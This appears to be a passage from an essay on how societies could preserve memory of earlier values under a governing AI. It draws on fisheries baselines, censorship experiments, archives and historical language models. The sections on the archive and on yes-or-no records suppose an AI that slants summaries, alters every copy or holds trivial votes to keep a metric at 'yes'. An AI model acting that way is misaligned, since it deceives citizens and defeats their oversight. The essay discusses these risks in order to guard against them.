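| Meetings she attended | 2 | nearly all | no record |
| Share of adults at a typical meeting | 20% | more than half | 11% |
| Did the vote decide the route of a road? | yes | yes | yes |
| Satisfaction with how the town decided things, out of 10 | 5 | 9 | no record |

Marta remembers twice as many meetings as she reported in the original survey, and remembers being much more satisfied with them. The researcher also finds Otto, who is the same age and likes the AI. He remembers three meetings and a satisfaction of 2, although he too had answered 6 and 5 in the original survey. Marta and Otto err in opposite directions, as in the German study, but both say that the vote settled where the road went.

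When the researcher asks what has improved, Marta says the roads are quieter and the hospital is far better. She adds that two landowners used to do most of the talking at the meetings, which hardly fits her story of a town that governed itself.

The first half of Marta's claim is false, because only about one adult in nine came to a typical meeting. She is right in the second half about roads, which the town can no longer decide on. A 20-year-old neighbour who says that nothing has changed is also telling the truth about his own lifetime, since the last binding vote took place long before he was born. The researcher would still want older minutes. If they showed that 30% of adults attended twenty years before the AI arrived, part of the decline would have happened under human government, and Marta might be blaming the AI for a decline that began before it arrived.

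Marta and Otto have lived under both systems, so they qualify as judges in Mill's test, but she would be comparing the AI with meetings she remembers as better than they were, and he with meetings he remembers as worse. They can still tell the researcher things that aren't in the table. The blog post *Double vision* suggests that old people can see a period both as it looks now and as it looked to those living through it. Marta may be wrong about how many people came to the meetings but still be able to explain why someone who lost a vote went home and put up with the road.

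### When the last witness dies

If people live to 80 and adults are spread evenly by age, then 30 years after the last vote in the old system, half of all adults will have voted in it. After 45 years only a quarter will have, all of them over 65, and after 60 years nobody will. The people who remain are also not a random sample of those who were there, because richer people tend to live longer, and people who hated the town may have left it.

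If people lived to 120, the last voter would die a hundred years after the last vote, and people who had voted would still be a majority after 45 years. They could insist on getting their votes back as well as testify to what was lost. *Why Social Change Slows When People Live Longer* (2025) concludes from Inglehart's work that longer lives slow changes in a society's values. Longer lives would therefore slow both the erosion of values under an AI and moral progress. If people lived to 150, some of today's voters would have grown up in the 1880s, when hardly any country let women vote. Historians would be glad to interview them, but many women might be uneasy about them still voting.

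Longer lives would also mean relying on much older memories. At 120, Marta would be describing meetings she attended 95 years earlier, and a researcher could check her account only because somebody had asked her about the meetings when she was 25.

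## Can records of earlier values restore the reference point?

Marta's survey answers and the town's minutes would outlast everyone who had attended the meetings, and records like these would then be the only source on earlier values. Restoring a baseline requires that the records exist, that people read them, and that the version they read is faithful to the original. The best experiment on readership suggests that most people won't read an archive just because it is open.

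### How ecologists rebuilt lost baselines

Scientists have no ordinary fisheries data on the Florida Keys reefs from before 1979, and by then people had fished them heavily for years. But a professional photographer had taken pictures of tourists at the dock in Key West, where passengers on the day boats hung their biggest fish on a board to see who had won a small prize. Loren McClenachan came across hundreds of these pictures in the county library while researching a doctoral thesis, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Historical Photographs Expose Decline in Florida's Reef Fish, New Scripps Study Finds*.

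The boards had stayed the same size, so McClenachan (2009), in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, could use them as a ruler. The study measured 865 fish in the old photographs and another 410 that the same two companies' boats landed in 2007:

| Period | Fish measured | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1960 | 424 | 91.7 cm |
| 1965–1979 | 400 | 90.0 cm |
| 1980–1985 | 41 | 59.5 cm |
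| 2007 | 410 | 42.4 cm |

Average weight fell from 19.9 kg to 2.3 kg. Fishing bans on two of the largest species explain some of this, but the decline remained when McClenachan left out the protected species. The averages also don't show an early change in which species were caught. Between the first two periods, the typical length hardly changed, but large groupers fell from 66% of the catch by weight to 33% as other big fish replaced them on the board.

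Passengers paid about the same throughout, between $40 and $48 a day in 2007 dollars, and the number of passengers didn't fall from 1982 to 2006. McClenachan sees this as a sign of a shifted baseline. But some passengers may have been paying just for a day at sea, and first-time visitors had no baseline to shift.

Old photographs can mislead, because people prefer to photograph big fish. *So Long and Thanks for All the Fish*, a study of a Galápagos grouper, warns that its few archival images might over-represent trophies or leave them out, and that no information recorded with the images shows which. The Key West pictures are better evidence because the boats, the boards and the reason for taking the picture stayed the same. But they begin too late, because commercial boats had caught groupers there since at least the 1880s and had reduced the sharks in the 1930s and 1940s. *Historical changes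 (1905-present) in catch size and composition reflect altering fisheries practices* found that the total catch on one Caribbean island had already dropped by 60% in the half-century before about 1960, despite nylon lines and faster boats.

Other traces go back much further. A fish's ear bone grows in layers, and the chemistry of each layer depends on the water the fish was swimming in. Barium is plentiful in estuaries, so a lot of it near the core suggests the fish grew up in one. Lilkendey, Hegg and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Shifting Baselines*, analysed 213 ear bones of New Zealand snapper. They took 63 from Māori rubbish heaps of the 13th to 18th centuries, 20 from a government collection made in 1975, and 130 from recent recreational catches. In the three groups from the rubbish heaps, between 80% and 100% of the fish had this barium pattern. Half of the 1975 fish had it, and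 only 30% of the recent ones.

Lilkendey and colleagues blame the mud that washed into estuaries as settlers cleared land, and call New Zealand's industrial revolution the tipping point. But they have no bones from between the 18th century and 1975, so they can't date the change that closely. The two patterns also overlap a great deal, scoring about 0.05 on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). The bones can't show how many snapper there used to be, but they do give conservationists a target they can test, since young snapper returning to the estuaries would show up in the barium.

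### What is the equivalent for a value?

Records that people left for some other purpose, such as discarded fish heads or photographs of people posing with a grouper, can be more trustworthy than testimony, because the people who left them had no reason to make the past look better. Historians of ordinary life use such records too. Hans-Joachim Voth, one of the two economists who studied the plague massacres, wanted to know how long Londoners worked in the 18th century, when nobody surveyed them. He went through statements from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, in which witnesses mentioned what they had been doing when the crime took place. He found that Londoners worked many more days a year in 1800 than in 1760, largely because they had stopped taking Mondays off. This custom, called "Saint Monday", had been well established, but few people today know that it existed.

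A historian of self-government under an AI would have several kinds of record to draw on:

| Record | What it preserves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Ordinary people's opinions, in comparable numbers | Anything nobody thought to ask, and nearly everything before the 1930s |
| Laws | What the authorities allowed, with dates | Whether anybody obeyed, and whatever custom settled without a law |
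| Diaries | Reasons and feelings | People who could not write or had no time to |
| Court records | Daily life, often described in passing | Disputes that people settled among themselves |
| Time-use data | Hours spent on each activity | Why people did it |

Surveys contain the least evidence about the values everyone shares, because pollsters ask about things people disagree on. No pollster in 1950 asked whether human beings should decide the route of a road, since nobody else could have done it. A historical language model, trained only on texts from before a chosen date, would have the same gap.

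The largest gap is tacit practice, the part of a skill that people can perform but can't fully describe. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from the published papers alone, even though the physicists were experts and the papers were accurate and only a few years old. The laboratories that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser and who passed on details they hadn't known were important.

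Minutes of a town meeting are much worse instructions than a physics paper because they record the motion and the vote count, but not how the chairwoman knew when to cut off a speaker or why the winners bought the losers a drink. Someone who revived the meetings from the minutes might resemble the children in MacIntyre's story who memorize the periodic table without understanding it.

The founders could narrow the gap while the meetings still took place by filming them in full, including the dull parts, and filming the conversations on the steps afterwards. They could also ask an outsider to chair a meeting, then write down every mistake that made the residents wince, because people often can't state a rule until somebody breaks it.

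### Most people do not look

An archive that anyone can consult is a little like an uncensored internet connection. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, the economists Chen and Yang (2019) tested what happens when people are given such a connection. They recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing, of whom 1,372 stayed to the end. They gave a free tool for bypassing censorship to a random two-thirds of the students who weren't already doing so. The tool worked for 18 months, took less than a minute to set up, and would normally have cost $25 a month.

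Only 55% of the students who received just the tool ever switched it on, while 86% of those who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Active users of the tool mostly went to Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news.

Another group received the tool and, for two months, newsletters from Chen and Yang introducing blocked news sites and explaining that these covered sensitive events differently. The newsletters had no visible effect. For the next two months, students could earn $2.50 for each of four quiz answers available on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Those who had switched on the tool were soon spending 5.6 minutes a week on the site.

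Students who had been encouraged kept reading after the payments stopped. Over the following year, they spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the site than those who had only received the tool. That difference is meaningful because paying subscribers in the United States averaged only about 13 minutes a week. When the free period ended, 23% of the encouraged group paid to renew.

Reading also changed what they thought. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from Stanford's SCCEI research centre, reports that the newly exposed students were 42% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong, and that their trust in the Chinese government was 21% lower. The shift was smaller on an index of all the outcomes together, where the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

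Almost none of the students looked where the newsletters told them to, although Yang's practical lesson for the American Economic Association was "We need to tell people where to look." They needed a reason to go once, and after that many found it worth going back. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had stayed away because they underestimated the value of the information, not because politics frightened or bored them.

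People under a governing AI would probably make the same mistake about the minutes of old town meetings, and they would have less reason to read them. The news from abroad was relevant to the students' savings and careers, while a vote held 150 years ago affects nobody's plans. There would also be no ban to make them curious. Some of the students spent more time reading *The Economist* when they realised that the authorities had blocked it.

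Encouragingly, the students who had been paid to read the news also began spending more time on Wikipedia. Chen and Yang guess that they were looking up earlier events that the censors had hidden. If so, reading about current events made them curious about the past. Similarly, a resident annoyed about a road outside her house might be the most likely person to look up how the town used to settle such things.

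She would then have to tell others. When one student in the experiment knew about a sensitive event from foreign news, a roommate's chance of answering a quiz question about it rose by 12.7 percentage points, or about one extra roommate in eight. Chen and Yang calculate that giving every student free access would leave China's censorship intact, but that adding encouragement would eventually inform nearly all of them. A society probably could not rely on a few enthusiasts to read its archive and spread the word. It would do better to have everyone study the archive once, perhaps for a week at school, with questions they could answer only by reading the originals.

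### What makes a record felt

Getting people to look at records doesn't help if they don't care about what they find. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the research team's own account, describes what led to the experiments in which yes-or-no climate data made a bigger impression than average temperatures. A student at Princeton noticed that her town had no dramatic floods or fires, but that Lake Carnegie had gone several winters without freezing. She learned from old newspapers and long-term residents how many people used to skate there, and that they missed it.

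In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, people saw graphs of either winter temperatures or lake freezes in a fictional town, with equally strong trends in both. Those who saw the freezes gave higher ratings even for how much the temperature had changed. The difference in perceived impact was 0.40 standard deviations, based on 799 people. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the freezes would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the temperatures about 61% of the time, which is a useful but modest effect.

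The graphs showed no skaters, so the yes-or-no form must have produced some of the effect by itself. But the researchers accept that an emotional connection could add to it, and the Princeton story suggests how. "The lake no longer freezes" can remind a reader of Saturdays she spent skating with her friends, while most people would struggle to feel anything about a rise of two degrees. An AI that reported to each 20-year-old on her ancestors' decisions could therefore include a personal comparison alongside the totals: "At your age your great-grandmother voted on the river road. No vote is planned for this year." Whether this would lead anybody to act is unknown, and the researchers leave the effect on action to future work.

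Yes-or-no records can fail to show a large decline, as the earlier model illustrates. Suppose a town starts with an average of six road votes a year, and the average falls by 0.5% a year. If the yearly number varies randomly around the average $\lambda$ (a Poisson distribution), the chance of at least one vote is $1 - e^{-\lambda}$. After 200 years the average is only 2.2, but the record would still be "yes" in 89% of years.

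A higher threshold would show the decline far more clearly. The town would hold four or more votes in 85% of years at the start and in only 18% after 200 years. Whoever picks the threshold therefore decides how soon people notice the decline. An AI that had to report only whether the town had voted could also keep the answer at "yes" by holding one ballot a year on something trivial, such as the colour of the benches. The founders would have to fix several thresholds in advance and say which kinds of vote counted.

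### When the AI keeps the archive

All this assumes that what people read is genuine. A governing AI would probably store the archive, answer questions about it, and translate it once the language had changed. It would then control the evidence people used to judge it.

Forgery is the easier danger to deal with, because cryptographic hashes can expose it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is always 64 characters for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second file that matches a given string. If the founders publish the hash of the minutes, anyone can later hash the archive's copy and check whether the two match.

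Linking the hashes protects the whole series:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, D_n)$$

Here $D_n$ is the set of documents for year $n$, $h_{n-1}$ is the previous year's hash, the bars mean that the two are joined end to end, and $H$ is the hash function. Altering a word in year 12 changes the hash for that year and every later year. A citizen who had copied down only last year's 64-character hash could detect a change anywhere in two centuries of records. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a scheme of this kind in 1991. From 1995 their company printed a hash every week among the classified advertisements in the *New York Times*, so anyone forging an old document would have had to alter copies of the newspaper in libraries all over the world.

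A failed check shows that a record has changed, but recovering the original requires a copy held by somebody else. Libraries in other countries, churches and universities could each keep one, partly on paper so that people can read it without a machine. They would need their own staff and money. If after eighty years they all used the AI to catalogue and repair their holdings, the institutions would still be formally separate, but the AI could alter every copy.

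Hash functions also become less secure over time. Researchers learned to create two different files with the same hash under the older function MD5 in 2004, and under its successor SHA-1 in 2017. Once a function is broken in this way, an archivist who had prepared two versions of a document in advance could swap one for the other undetected. Over 200 years, the keepers would have to rehash everything several times, each time with a newer function and before the old one failed.

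Copies and hashes don't show whether a document was true when somebody filed it, or what nobody filed. They also don't prevent slanted interpretation, which may be the greater danger. Suppose the resident who no longer has the old concept of deciding asks the AI why the town chose the longer road, and the AI explains that the town found the longer road to be better. She has learned the wrong thing, even though every hash matches and every copy agrees. Unlike readers of Chaucer, who know they need notes, she wouldn't know that she needed a translator, because she uses the word "decide" every day.

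Summaries give even more room for slant, since a summary has to leave most things out. An outside body could check a random sample against the originals. If 1% of the summaries were slanted, a check of 300 would include at least one slanted summary about 95% of the time. But the auditors would have to recognise the slant, and they would have grown up under the AI too. Some of them would need to spend years learning to read old documents without its help, as classicists learn to read Latin.

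### Grok and the rewriting of an encyclopedia

In June 2025 Elon Musk, the founder and owner of the AI company xAI, proposed something similar. He said that its model Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors" (The Decoder, *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*). According to Ngo (2025), in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*, xAI would then retrain Grok on the corrected version, because models trained on uncorrected data contained too much "garbage".

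Musk has a point about the errors, but one company would decide what counted as an error and then train the next model on its own decisions. A few months earlier, an xAI employee had told Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed the change and called it unauthorised.

On 27 October 2025 Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia of about 885,000 articles that Grok had written or adapted. It was a more modest project than rewriting all knowledge. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared nearly all of it with Wikipedia. More than half of the articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these were very close to the originals. The rest differed more, and were 13 times as likely as the same articles on Wikipedia to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted. The blacklist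 reflects the editors' own judgement, but Grokipedia also relied more on sources that ratings from outside Wikipedia classed as low-quality. The paper discloses that Triedman works part-time for a company linked to Wikipedia.

*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) bears more closely on slant. The researchers mapped who did what to whom in articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and found much the same story in both encyclopedias. On some topics, though, the opening sections differed in their evaluative language, such as how much praise or conflict they contained. Grok was also more likely to rewrite articles that Wikipedia's editors had recently fought over. These shifts were limited, but a check on names and dates would miss them. For example, a history of the town meetings could keep every vote and every speaker but change "lively" to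 "quarrelsome" throughout.

Readers can suggest corrections to Grokipedia, but an AI decides whether to accept them. In August 2026 Renée DiResta and Ronald Robertson reported that the AI had stopped making these decisions in April. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) quotes their analysis of about 225,000 suggested edits, where they found none accepted or rejected in the previous three months. Grokipedia's article on SpaceX did not mention that the company had gone public in June.

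DiResta and Robertson also found that the log of past edits had changed. Grokipedia seems to have rewritten its articles en masse in March, and the system then relabelled some accepted corrections as rejected. The article on the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved edits from its launch week, and nine of them now appeared as rejected, although the text apparently still included them. The relabelling looks like a software fault rather than a deliberate change. They could detect it only because the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, had saved its own copy of the log.

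In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports finding 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him, which was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Another article mixed up his life with that of a dead baseball manager of the same name. Adair still thinks that AI is good at finding obscure details that human editors miss, which would be useful for an archive of old values. But he caught the errors by comparing the article with his own life, and nobody will be able to check an article about town meetings 200 years ago that way.

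Wikipedia still exists, so anyone who doubts Grokipedia can compare the two. If people had stopped maintaining Wikipedia once a longer, free alternative appeared, this comparison would gradually have become less useful. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) observes that newer versions of Grokipedia already depend less on Wikipedia's text, which makes the changes harder to trace line by line.

### Keeping the practice instead of the paper

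People can preserve tacit skills by using them, even though no document can. Carpenters at Ise, Japan's most revered Shinto shrine, rebuild its main buildings every 20 years on an empty plot next to the old ones. The first rebuilding was in 690, the 62nd was in 2013, and the next is due in 2033. Other craftspeople remake the shrine's treasures, including swords and textiles.

The 20-year interval lets a carpenter help with one rebuilding at 25, lead the next at 45 and advise on a third at 65. If Ise were rebuilt every 60 years, everyone who had worked on one rebuilding would be dead or very old by the next. Civil wars stopped the rebuilding for more than a hundred years in the 15th and 16th centuries, and historians think some details of the design changed as a result.

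The 2013 rebuilding of Ise used over ten thousand cypress logs and cost more than 50 billion yen, roughly half a billion dollars at the time. Preserving the building technique did not stop the shrine's meaning from changing. Before 1945 the Japanese government made Ise the centre of a nationalist state cult, although the carpenters were still cutting much the same joints.

A town could copy the idea cheaply. Its founders could require residents to plan one road in every twenty at a public meeting, without advice from the AI. If these roads cost 10% more than the AI's, the total road budget would rise by only 0.5%. Each generation would learn to chair a meeting from people who had chaired one. The road would have to matter to residents, and the AI would have to build it even if they chose badly. Otherwise the meeting would become a ceremony, with the AI quietly changing the road's location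 afterwards.

### Communities that live by older rules

Marine biologists can also recover a baseline by leaving some of the sea alone. McClenachan cites surveys that found over 60 times as much weight of top predators per unit of area around the remote north-western Hawaiian Islands as around the heavily fished main islands. In the Line Islands of the central Pacific, top predators made up 85% of the weight of reef fish on the most protected reefs and 19% on more heavily fished ones. A young diver who visits both kinds of reef can see the difference without relying on anyone's memory or summary.

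The nearest human equivalent may be the Amish, about 400,000 people in North America who live by the rules of their church. They drive horse-drawn buggies and run their own schools, and most groups do without mains electricity. A visitor can see what a neighbourhood is like when people need each other's help to raise a barn.

The Amish are a poor sample of the past, though. They were already a religious minority in 1800, so they preserve their own way of life, not the average farmer's. They have also changed since then. Each congregation decides which technologies to accept, and many allow a telephone in a shed at the end of the lane but not in the house. For a governing AI, the most interesting thing about them is arguably that they still decide together whether a convenience is worth having. But a reserve for values will always drift along with the society around it.

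A community that keeps earlier values alive depends on the goodwill of whoever governs the territory around it. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Justice William O. Douglas objected in a partial dissent that the Court had considered the parents' wishes but not the children's. He wrote that a child who wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut might have to break with the Amish tradition. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a "right to an open future", which their parents may not close off before the children are old enough to choose.

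Defenders of the Amish reply that young people choose whether to join the church. They join by adult baptism, usually around the age of 20, and roughly 85% do. But those who leave have eight years of schooling and may have to live apart from everyone they know. This is the problem of adaptive preference again. Anyone who doubts that contented citizens have freely accepted the AI's rule should have similar doubts about contented Amish 20-year-olds. In both cases, it matters what alternatives people knew about and what they would have had to give up to take them.

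More people would also die in a community without the AI's medicine. Suppose 150 children a year are born in a reference town, and one in 500 would die under human doctors but survive in the AI's hospitals. Over 200 years, 60 children would die so that everyone else could have a community to compare themselves with, which would be hard to justify to their parents and much harder to justify to the children themselves.

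A town meant to preserve self-government could use the AI's medicine and still make its own decisions about roads, schools and taxes. It would not be a clean control group, but its neighbours could at least visit a place where people made decisions by voting. The founders could guarantee every child there the same schooling as children elsewhere, a paid year outside at 18, and a home and a job for anyone who left.

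Young people from other towns could spend a year there too. Mill's test needs judges who have lived both ways, and these visitors would keep supplying them after the founding generation has died. Volunteers would mostly be people who already liked the idea of meetings, so inviting people by lottery would give a fairer verdict, provided that enough of them agreed to come.

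## Can a language model trained on old texts speak for earlier generations?

Two hundred years after the last town meeting, a resident might think of a question that nobody asked the people who attended. Those people are dead, and the answer isn't in the minutes. She might turn to a historical language model, trained only on texts written up to a chosen date, and question it much as the researcher questioned Marta.

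A language model learns to predict the next word of a text. If it were trained only on texts written before 1914, it would continue a question about debt or marriage with words likely to follow it in writing of that period. It would also lack hindsight, whereas sixty years of AI rule have affected Marta's memories of the meetings. *TimeCapsule* (2026), which describes a model of 19th-century English, treats this lack of hindsight as an advantage.

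The psychologist Michael Varnum and three colleagues suggested to behavioural scientists in 2024 that language models trained on old texts could stand in for people who can no longer be studied. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), the historian Benjamin Breen compares using one to talking to the collective consciousness of an era.

An early attempt, *Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English* (Hosseini, Beelen and colleagues, 2021), released models that were useful for studying the language but could not hold a conversation. Another, ProgressGym (2024), aimed to help AI systems keep up with moral progress instead of locking in one period's values. It further trained modern models on texts from each century since the 13th, but those models had already been trained on the modern web.

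In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested GPT-1914, a language model trained from scratch only on books from 1880 to 1914. It had 774 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and cost about $1,440 in computing. Its style fitted the period well, but its output was less coherent than that of larger models. The researchers also gave the modern model GPT-4o twenty examples of period prose to imitate, but the results still read like the 21st century. Further training on period passages worked better. Even so, when experts tried to pick the genuine answer out of four, they chose it 56% of the time and the further-trained model's answer 30% of the time.

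### Keeping the future out

Current models are much larger. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. It was trained on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English written between 1700 and 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie 1930, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, including newspapers, patents and court decisions. Its training text stops at the end of 1930 because most later works are still under copyright in the United States.

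Old books pick up later additions, such as library stamps, footnotes and new introductions. Luo and colleagues removed as many as they could, but TypewriterLM still gave November 1918 as the date when Czechoslovakia became a republic, and an earlier version described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to long-running publications. The journal of the US House of Representatives began in 1789, for example, so its 20th-century volumes were dated 1789 and stayed in the training data. Talkie's makers used a program to find and remove anachronistic documents, yet Talkie can still give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

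Luo and colleagues tested several models on 1,744 historical events to measure leaks. Under strict marking, the better version of TypewriterLM answered correctly on 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it. Talkie answered correctly on 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and none of those after it. The result is more reassuring for Talkie than for TypewriterLM, because a model that reproduces so little of its training text would seldom reveal a leak.

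Leaked dates are also relatively easy to catch. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that later social values may have leaked in too, and that these are hard to detect because someone has to draw them out of the model and judge them. For example, an editor's 1960s introduction to an older book could bring in later attitudes to servants or women without mentioning any events.

Teaching the model to converse can also let modern influence in. A raw language model only continues a text, so developers train it on example questions and answers. They have to create these examples, because no real conversations exist between someone from 1913 and someone from today. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed each example answer to contain only words from the old passage it was based on, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "thou". Claude, a modern model, wrote the first 1,000 questions, which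 people then checked. The researchers trained TypewriterLM itself to write questions for almost 288,000 more answers.

Talkie's makers began with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. They then had Claude rate Talkie's replies and trained it towards the ones Claude preferred. The average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but a smaller version of Talkie spoke in lists after this training, like a modern chatbot. Levine and colleagues admit that this kind of training inevitably makes Talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and they hope to use historical models as judges instead. Lists are easy to recognise as out of place in 1930, but it would be much harder to notice if a judge had rewarded Talkie for being slightly more tolerant, or slightly less religious, than its sources.

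### A test of 866 questions

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Its 866 questions come from 187 texts, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. The researchers started with books chosen at random and dropped famous authors, whose work modern models might have memorised. They then added books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and works published in cities such as Bombay and Dublin.

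The model fills a gap in a passage in 359 of the questions and writes a short passage or a line of dialogue in another 273. The other 234 test knowledge and reasoning. Some of these could not have been answered in the period the model is speaking from. For example, a model answering from the viewpoint of a 1924 radio handbook should decline to explain the advantages of the ferrite rod antenna, which did not exist until the 1940s.

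Each question specifies a context, because people in 1876 disagreed with each other as much as people do now. One question is how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, answered as an Indian nationalist historian would have in 1922. The genuine answer credits Indians themselves, while one of the wrong answers, from a British colonial report of 1882, credits Macaulay.

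Underwood and colleagues scored the models in two ways. Where they could see a model's internal probabilities, they checked whether it gave the genuine answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Historical training helped a great deal on this measure. The basic version of Talkie ranked the genuine answer highest in 39.5% of the gap-filling questions, compared with 18.2% for a model of the same design trained on the modern web.

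In the other method, models wrote their own answers and Claude judged them. On 520 simpler questions, an answer passed if Claude considered it at least as good as the genuine one, without being told which was which. The remaining 346 questions allowed partial credit. Claude compared each answer with several genuine and wrong ones, two at a time, and the researchers converted the wins and losses into a strength, $\theta$, much as chess organisations rate players:

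$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

They then turned the difference $\Delta$ between an answer's strength and the average strength of the genuine answers into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2.2+b\Delta)}}$$

The researchers estimated $b$ from answers whose quality they knew, and chose the constant 2.2 so that an answer as strong as the average genuine one would score 0.90. On a question about coastal guns in 1861, GPT-4o wrote that older smooth-bore guns and new rifled ones would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". The answer scored only 0.16, probably because an engineer in 1861 would not have been so sure that rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones.

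These are some of the results, out of 100:

| Model | Filling gaps | Writing passages | Knowledge and reasoning | Fit with the decade's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie 1930 (conversational) | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

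The best commercial models beat Talkie on every measure, even at matching the style of a particular decade. Underwood and colleagues estimate that every ten points of difference between two models' scores for writing passages adds about five percentage points to the chance that a human reader will prefer the higher-scoring model. By that estimate, readers would choose GPT-5.6's answer over Talkie's about 69% of the time.

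Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model is fully persuasive yet. The best ones still exaggerate whatever differs most from modern manners, so characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women become too pious. A resident who asked about her ancestors' values might therefore get an answer that made them seem stranger than they were. But scores for writing passages rose from 26.0 to 71.7 in about two years. The researchers also found that models trained to reason could usually tell their own poor answers from genuine ones, so the first convincing historical chatbots may be modern models that review their own answers for mistakes, rather than models with no knowledge of the present.

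### Modern models understate how much values change

On these scores, a resident might do better to ask a large modern model to play her ancestors. But writing in the style of 1880 is easier than knowing how much people's values have changed since then.

In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) asked six modern models to predict the results of real surveys from 72 countries. Each of the 10,360 test cases used one question that people in the same country had answered in two years between 1985 and 2022. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018. In 80 to 87% of the cases where opinion had clearly moved, a model's predictions for the two years were both closer to the real result from just one of those years.

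*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) found something similar with four newer models. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically captured between 45% and 68% of the change. In six other countries, values had reversed direction. Testing each of the four models on all six reversals gave 24 results, and the models reproduced the reversal in only 4 of them.

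Suppose a modern model likewise recovered half of the change in the earlier example, where 1,000 decisions became 367 over 200 years. The resident would get an estimate of about 684 past decisions from it, and she would conclude that 46% of decisions had gone, when the real figure was 63%. This is only an illustration, since both studies cover a few decades of survey answers. But it suggests that a modern model could write flawless Victorian prose and still have a shifted baseline.

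### Do the models represent people or paper?

Thierry Poibeau argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) that historical models represent surviving texts and do not simulate past minds or populations. Those texts depend on who could write, what kinds of writing people did, and what somebody kept. Poibeau distinguishes between claims about texts, public discourse, and a whole population, and claims about a whole population need the most support.

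Daniel Göttlich, Dominik Loibner and Hans-Joachim Voth, who have built historical models, warn in *History LLMs* (2025) that such models may reproduce the hierarchies of the archives they are trained on. A farmhand who could not write appears in Harvard's books mainly in the words of people who employed him or preached to him. The Old Bailey trial records, which preserve some ordinary people's speech, make up about 0.07% of TypewriterLM's text.

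Historians learn a lot from the same lopsided archives that these models are trained on, and they can also train a model on diaries or trial records alone. But a historian who reads that farmhands were content knows that a landowner wrote it, whereas a model blends the landowner's sentence with millions of others and gives no source.

Blending also hides disagreement within a period. Asking for a particular speaker helps, at least with modern models. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 questions with mismatched contexts, its score for writing passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so it had been using the information about the intended speaker. Talkie may be worse at imitating a particular speaker, because training on a century of text doesn't teach a model which decade or social class each sentence came from.

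Another objection is that Claude, as a judge, may reward a modern idea of the past. To check the partial-credit scores, Underwood and colleagues asked six people to choose between pairs of answers. The six agreed with the scoring 68.9% of the time and with each other 66.7% of the time. So Claude seems about as good a judge as a human reader, but since these readers were modern too, the check doesn't rule out a modern bias.

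Devereaux (2026) argues in *Success Without Measure* that the methods used to make old texts scoreable also determine what counts as evidence of success, so a good score does not show that anyone has measured past psychology. *Chronologic* compares texts with other texts, so a model could get a perfect score without showing what a typical Victorian believed.

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence of another kind. It compared Talkie's moral positions with early opinion polls and found that they agreed on five of eight items. If each item had two possible answers, tossing a coin would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls also came after Talkie's cutoff, so some opinions may have changed in between.

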